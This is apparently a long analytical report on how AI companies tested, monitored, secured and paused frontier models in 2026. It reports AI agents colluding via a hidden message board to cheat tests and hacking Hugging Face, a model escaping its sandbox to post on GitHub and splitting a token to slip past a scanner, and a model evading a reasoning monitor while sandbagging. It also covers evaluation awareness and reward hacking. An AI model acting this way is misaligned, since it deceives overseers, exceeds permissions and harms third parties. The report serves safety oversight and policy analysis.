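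GPT-4o also received testing outside that one week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on successive snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024. They had about two months before the launch, and some of their work came after the public already had the model. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it let the company keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed, but it could only help if a one-week test could find the problem.

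In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it described the change to the newspaper. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

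OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Comparing six months with a few days is a little unfair to OpenAI. The six months cover all of the company's use and testing of GPT-4 before launch, while the few days are the time particular testers had with a model. Software can also run a set of questions in an afternoon that once took people weeks. But automation mostly speeds up tests people have already thought of. If GPT-4's testers needed two months to notice some of its capabilities, a week of automated questions could easily have missed them.

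### What outside testers get

Outside evaluators often get even less time. METR had an early version of GPT-4.5 for the week before the model's release in 2025, according to a copy of METR's account on Longterm Wiki.

Testers have had deeper access in some cases in 2026, but still only for a short time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) had the final version, a version without the usual refusals, and the model's raw reasoning. It couldn't get a clear measurement, because Sol's score depended heavily on how METR treated its attempts to cheat. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text that METR published.

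METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before Anthropic released it in September. It ran five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify whether it complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers could easily assume that a new model described as "independently tested" had been checked for both.

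Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. On two of those days, it had high-volume access with the model's reasoning visible. It never had access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, in what it described as limited time. It found that Astra had abilities that could help the model avoid monitoring. The institute could not finish its tests of longer tasks, so it made no claim about how well monitoring would work on Astra overall. OpenAI released the model with those tests unfinished, although it had run its own and reported worrying results.

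Better access doesn't always produce a clear answer either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

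### Models that recognise a test

Even a long, careful test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Apollo found written signs of evaluation awareness in 41% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting.

Astra otherwise did well. In a simulated research job, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing.

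More runs would not have settled the matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary sessions, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of their runs. With ten times as many runs, they would measure that 0.1% more precisely but still underestimate the rate in ordinary use by a factor of ten. To correct the error, they would need to know how often the model recognises a test, but they can only count the times it writes that it has recognised one.

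OpenAI tried to account for models' awareness of being tested when it simulated Astra's behaviour on past coding tasks from its own staff. After it excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed signs of this awareness, Astra still produced about 57% fewer serious warnings than Sol. That is encouraging, but the method can't exclude awareness that didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

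The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. When the UK institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model sometimes attacked software projects it had not been asked to touch, and created fake identities to win the trust of their developers. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the attacks are weaker evidence of danger. The institute was still running experiments to find out whether this was the case, and it noted that models from other companies had attacked parts of real systems after wrongly calling them simulated.

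Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a bigger problem for release decisions because a low capability score can end a delay. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model did try to sandbag.

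Extra time is more useful if testers spend it on making tests harder to recognise. OpenAI tried to do this by building its simulation from real tasks and recreating the files and tools around them. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 43% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning nevertheless showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mix of models.

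## The monitoring, alignment and security work that release waits for

Tests can't establish how a model will behave in ordinary use, so companies also work on detecting bad behaviour, making it less likely and limiting the damage it can do. OpenAI gave the most detailed public account of this work on 18 August 2026, four weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra's hacking ability was the other reason for them, but the requirements are easiest to understand alongside what went wrong in July.

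### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the cybersecurity test they were taking. Most of the activity came from a research model that was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI never meant to release.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions two other victims: a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of a service that OpenAI didn't name.

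Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the same name, Greenblatt (2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not assess how well its safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would work, and the main account of both is OpenAI's own.

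OpenAI could have stepped in much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed an internal service, the security team opened an incident and fixed the flaws it knew about. The leaders handling that incident didn't realise the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

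OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It also left off the protections it puts around models for customers. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve the monitoring, which may do worse on an unfamiliar problem. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and they had not acted effectively on the signs in May and June. OpenAI's technical report therefore adds incident response as a fourth part of the plan, alongside monitoring, alignment and security. The company is writing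 clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages. First, small detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and everything that led up to the event, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

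This arrangement makes it affordable to check everything, because the expensive investigators examine only a small part of it. But the first stage limits the whole system, because the investigators can't examine anything that stage doesn't pass on.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Before the incident, it focused its monitoring on frontier RL runs and models in internal use, which it considered the riskiest. Since 7 August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, including outside training and testing, and it later extended this to its other models' internal use.

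OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which rightly makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

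If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a model can continue for about an hour after the system first detects a problem, and detection itself may come some time after the harmful action. The first 30 minutes is also a target that OpenAI may sometimes miss. Stopping the agents within an hour would probably have prevented most of the Hugging Face attack, which lasted days, but an hour is far too long if a model is deleting files or publishing confidential material. OpenAI says it eventually wants a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

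Anthropic has already automated the stop for a narrower set of problems, after incidents of its own. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times, after someone mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk RL environments.

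For most other internal use of agents, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, which reviews activity after it happens. When a monitor blocks activity immediately, each false alarm ends a legitimate task. This matters less in a hacking test than in a training run that takes weeks, which may be why neither company blocks everything automatically.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first defence against the model deliberately undermining human control. The framework gave no figures for response time or computing use to compare with OpenAI's.

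### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running the model) adds roughly 20% to the computing power it uses, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a company that monitored half of its inference would need about 10% more inference compute overall. If it couldn't get more chips, it would have to run about 9% less inference, or about 17% less if it monitored everything.

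OpenAI did not say what share of its computing it monitors, so the total cost of the monitoring is unknown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, the cost of monitoring continues for as long as the company runs the models. A company under pressure could save a lot by monitoring fewer workloads, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than a cancelled pause or an early launch.

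### Moving research to safer systems

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its workloads (jobs such as training runs and evaluations) one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

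The new standard mainly requires isolating workloads and networks. Code written by a model, and any software that a model's output could compromise, must run in a stronger sandbox (an isolated computing environment). OpenAI wants networks isolated so that a break-in at any single point is not enough to reach the internet or its other internal networks. It has also removed vulnerable shared services, reduced the number of permanent access rights and begun using its own models to run simulated attacks on these boundaries.

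The strictest version applies to Astra, to OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models and to all other cybersecurity work. On 18 August many Astra workloads had yet to move. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because researchers can't fix or test a model they aren't allowed to run.

The security work slowed OpenAI's most dangerous model but barely reduced the company's total use of computing power. In the week after new controls arrived, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

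Anthropic began tightening its security in early April, before the summer's incidents, because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights out or for a model to reach the internet.

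More recently, Anthropic has been replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code to make the weights harder to steal (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). It has also looked into doing its most important work on networks with no outside connection. In May it doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is more general and recommends a level of protection against weight theft for each capability threshold.

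A company also has to secure test environments that it doesn't run. Anthropic's main gap in July was in evaluations, especially those by outside partners. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices. Tests should have no internet access by default. Testers should tell the model exactly what it may and may not touch, check that the task is solvable, and monitor the run so they can end it if the model strays. Anthropic resumed outside cybersecurity tests only with these practices in place.

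### Training models to stay within their limits

Alignment work is meant to make such emergencies rare. OpenAI is improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, so that they detect and discourage unsafe actions in more kinds of task. It also trains models to be honest about what they have done and what they can do, and to stop exploiting weaknesses in scoring and oversight. It now applies these methods at more stages of training and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout, so that staff can find problems before the model is finished.

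Some of the new training responds to the July incident. The test that set it off had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not do a task as asked kept looking for another way to succeed. OpenAI is therefore rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks.

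Anthropic has concentrated on the training tasks. If a task is impossible without cheating, or easy to cheat on, training rewards the model for cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped making changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It required every repaired environment to pass a new review before going back into training. Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could make the reasoning less reliable for monitoring.

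An Anthropic experiment supports this approach. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. It behaved far worse than it had before this training, and far worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

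The experiment is good evidence that rewarding small cheats can lead to much more serious misbehaviour. It doesn't show how many bad environments are too many, because it put 80 of them together, whereas in real training they are a smaller share, mixed in with good ones. Anthropic also admits that reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed environments, and does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

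### Who does the work

All of this needs skilled people, most of whom are busy building the next model. In the spring, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Researchers also rotated off pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

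In the autumn, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and these transfers have no end date. On 30 November, Amodei said that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). OpenAI also moved staff to this work after the July incident but did not say how many.

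Moving a pretraining researcher to security speeds up the safety work and slows down the next model. The benefit to security will take time, because someone who is very good at making training efficient still has to learn how to defend a network. A six-week delay may end before the researchers who moved have achieved much.

### When the work is finished

A company can judge much of its monitoring and security work with fairly ordinary measures. For monitoring, it can measure the share of tool-using workloads that the monitors cover. It can also stage harmful behaviour and record how often the monitors detect it and how long staff take to stop it. For security, it can list the workloads that have moved to the new standard and pay experts to try to break in.

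Anthropic has set some public targets for monitoring and security work. It wants to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development, with AI systems searching them for threats, by 1 January 2027. It wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July.

These targets let a company tell whether it has done the work it planned, and an outside attacker's failure to get in is useful evidence of security. But meeting the targets would not prove that the systems are safe. OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox that failed in July, because nobody there knew about the flaws the agents would find.

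Alignment is harder to judge because it concerns what the model will do in untested situations. A company could still set conditions in advance, such as requiring that the model take no seriously harmful action in a large set of realistic tests, including simulations of past incidents. Staff would keep some of those tests out of training and repeat them at several stages. The company could then require several weeks of closely monitored internal use with a rate of serious incidents below a chosen limit.

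A model that passes every test may still misbehave after release. If it behaves well in all of 3,000 independent runs, testers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of runs.) At a million sessions a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 bad sessions daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Astra's results give good reason to doubt the second assumption.

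A model may also do well on a test because its developer prepared for that particular problem. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July incident. On that test, OpenAI reports, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the last one.

METR wants investigators to check whether a developer's fixes would reliably deal with the root causes of an incident. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI restarted its largest paused RL run on 28 August, two days after METR published an investigation that did not cover the planned fixes.

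Anthropic has struggled to define a target for alignment. In October it retired the alignment goal in its safety roadmap while it considers which goals would be most effective. A review of a sample of training data and rewards, one of the checks under that goal, had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. By contrast, Anthropic finished a goal for automated testing of its biological weapons safeguards early, because it had defined success beforehand. The automated system had to produce better findings than human competitors, and it matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons.

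Anthropic's argument about alignment combines several kinds of evidence. The sabotage section of its *Risk Report* (2026) draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the results of alignment tests. This approach can use more evidence than a single score, but readers can accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough.

Several critics think the companies are treating alignment too much like an engineering checklist. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that, leaving aside economic and social effects, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. Lifland argues for many years of slowdown because of a similar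 doubt.

These objections are stronger against building superintelligence than against releasing a particular model this year. A company can show that its current model is unlikely to do serious harm without solving alignment for every future system. That is less reassuring when the current model is helping to build its successor.

Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next generation of models, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It will extend the pause in pretraining if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. One commenter on the post asked whether there was any way to tell a meaningful pause from an ordinary gap between training runs. The difference would be clearer if Anthropic said beforehand which results would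 decide whether it starts or keeps waiting.

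## Slowing training and internal use before release

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards when they launched a model, because they worried mostly about what customers might do with it. In 2026, both began holding models back earlier, during training or before their own staff could use them freely. OpenAI did so partly because of the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, so delaying a launch would not have prevented it.

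The companies also use their models to build the next ones. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the change, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A company in this position could postpone every launch and still get faster at building more powerful models. To slow this progress, it has to limit training or internal use.

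### OpenAI's long-running model

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had cut off its own staff's access to one model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the model behaved in ways the company's tests had not caught.

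Earlier models would stop and report back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the challenge's instructions are to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Once it had a good method, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted its work on GitHub.

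OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This time the model had only revealed a useful training technique. If it had posted something dangerous, cutting off its access afterwards would have been too late.

In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to get them from the scoring system. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined when it ran, so the scanner did not detect the full token. The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

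A control that checks one action at a time can miss this sort of behaviour, because each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows an entire session. The monitor can stop the work and prompt the user to look more closely. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions, which its models had been bad at.

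To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Some of those ratings look lenient. In one case, the model tried without good reason to log into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

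OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. That is reassuring, though OpenAI relied on its own monitoring to detect any. Its account doesn't say when access stopped, how long the pause lasted or how many situations it replayed. The replays were also inexact, because the model didn't always repeat what it had attempted before.

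The fix was also narrow. OpenAI had improved its monitoring of one model in internal use, but it wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the cybersecurity tests where its agents' attack on Hugging Face began. It found evidence of that attack on 20 July, the same day it published this account.

### OpenAI's training pauses

On 7 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account, citing the Hugging Face incident as another reason and saying that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI also felt it had to prepare for similar developments outside the company, according to Axios.

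OpenAI held up several kinds of work for different lengths of time, which it described in the August post and in an update on 1 September:

| Work | What OpenAI did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters | Stopped it immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Some jobs had resumed by 18 August, after individual review |
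| RL training on the latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Astra jobs that did not meet the strictest security standard | Paused them until they did | A significant number were still waiting on 18 August |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | Put it on hold | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |

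The widely publicized two-week pause was limited. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune. OpenAI's wording also leaves out research models the company doesn't plan to release, although one such model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Only the broader stop in the first row of the table covered those models.

OpenAI didn't give start or end dates for the two weeks. It said they came after the Hugging Face incident and described them in the past tense on 18 August, so they must have fallen within the four weeks before that date. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety, which is right only if cutting off the long-running model doesn't count.

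The largest run matters more because OpenAI was holding back larger RL runs meant to train future versions of Astra. In August, the company said it would first use smaller runs and tests to see how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the largest run ten days later. In its September update, OpenAI's only explanation was that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then.

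The same update also included some encouraging test results. In one test, an automatic reviewer refuses one of the model's actions. The model can stop or look for a safer way to do the task, but it fails if it tries a similar command again or uses a badly configured setting to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

But this test measured Astra as it was at the time, and the restarted run could teach later versions to misbehave in new ways. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which is the right response. It did not say what result would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the requirement was.

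Outsiders can't check much else about the pauses either. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release, which helps confirm the delay but not the training pauses. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures for either. The reported 59% fall in computing power for Astra-class models is more specific, though outsiders have no independent measurement to check it against.

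It is also unclear when the smaller runs restarted, or whether OpenAI slowed down again. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote at the end of November that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by around six weeks in the autumn. The commenter gave no source or dates, so this is weak evidence of another pause.

### Anthropic's first training pause

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training too. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July.

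In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model initially believed it was in a simulation, and kept believing this after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. It was also willing to take harmful actions to finish its task.

Anthropic's two statements are hard to reconcile. If the pause followed the late-July incidents and lasted several weeks, it was probably still under way, or only just over, when Anthropic said it didn't need one. The company may have been referring to safeguards it had added since the incidents. Even so, the first statement gave readers no reason to think Anthropic had stopped any training.

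Less is known about this pause than about OpenAI's. Nolan's report doesn't identify the models, give dates or explain what evidence allowed training to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the companies' temporary slowdowns were "a good first step". But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and thought the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. Roon, a popular pseudonymous AI commentator, hoped the next pause would come before an incident instead of after one.

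### Anthropic's next model

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported another delay. He wrote that the company had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", moving it from November to January. He said that no security or safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The main aims were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

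The essay describes three separate measures. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model". The six weeks apply only to the third measure, which concerns pretraining the next model, one that doesn't exist yet. Some news reports described this as a delayed release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, giving researchers six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards, though the article quotes the essay's passage on two of the measures.

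Customers won't notice the pretraining delay for some time. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, including two released on 9 November. The next model should arrive later than it otherwise would have, but Anthropic has published no launch date to measure the delay against.

Anthropic also kept doing smaller-scale research and development. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei says he expects this to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". For example, researchers can test ideas on small models during the wait, then start the large run with a better method. The finished model would then be delayed by less than six weeks, though Amodei doesn't estimate how much less.

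Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". He says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, so the delay is a real concession if Anthropic had been ready to start in November.

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic delayed the training run or whether the wait is an ordinary gap between runs. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Amodei had claimed a delay so publicly that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the claim as cover to race ahead. The risk of a whistleblower offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against an optimistic account of when the run would otherwise have started, since employees may disagree about that.

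Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had dealt with over 18,000 internal security issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the delay helped, whereas Constantin lists the fixes as a separate achievement. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

Anthropic describes the measures as voluntary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a delay only if the company is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures, and Amodei did not claim that either was true. The stated reason for acting alone is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He says this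 also works to some extent through customers and the media.

This approach could plausibly spread a practice that outsiders can recognise and competitors can easily copy. A pretraining delay is harder to copy, because a competitor that doesn't follow gains six weeks. Amodei also concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

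### Delaying internal use

Anthropic delayed internal deployment of a model it had already trained, limiting its use while staff continued testing it and strengthened the monitoring and controls. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei did not name the model or say how long the limits lasted, who could still use it, or what result led Anthropic to lift them. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the delay was a much bigger step than Anthropic's 24-hour restriction on Claude Mythos Preview in February.

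Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Staff can still test the model or use it for safety research during that time. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it.

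The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and those versions then do the same. Amodei says people still have to take part in this work and understand it, but that models could do it alone "in the near future". According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay would prevent a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

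A fixed wait has little effect while each generation takes months. If a company needs 120 days to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and may add less because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait could double it. The wait would also limit a company that needed each new model to build the next to about 26 generations a year, however fast its research became.

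Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which would limit releases to between four and six a year. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends, and would still allow extremely fast releases. The Straits Times describes the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demand for new models.

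Fourteen days should at least allow many more of the long, realistic working sessions that Mythos Preview's 24-hour check lacked. But under its policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. If Anthropic decided this on the day training ended, the model could begin helping with its successor 16 days before the analysis was due.

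The rule also requires Anthropic to make difficult judgements about which models advance the frontier and when a model that gets repeated rounds of RL has finished training. It must separate capability research from ordinary engineering, which is hard because a model that fixes training software could speed up the next run without doing anything staff would call research. Checking how Anthropic makes these decisions would require access to its internal records, which its customers don't have.

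## Releasing first to selected users

A company can let selected outsiders use a finished model while it keeps working on the safeguards needed for a wider release. OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. On 14 February it announced the model but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

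OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model on 5 November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and shared the larger versions with research partners. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible the text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72, so OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model would add little risk. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse". By then, two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replica of the full model, so withholding the original did less to prevent misuse.

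The lack of evidence is hard to interpret, because OpenAI had published the weights and couldn't see what people did with the model. The big American companies now mostly keep their weights private, which lets them offer the same model to different users on different terms.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

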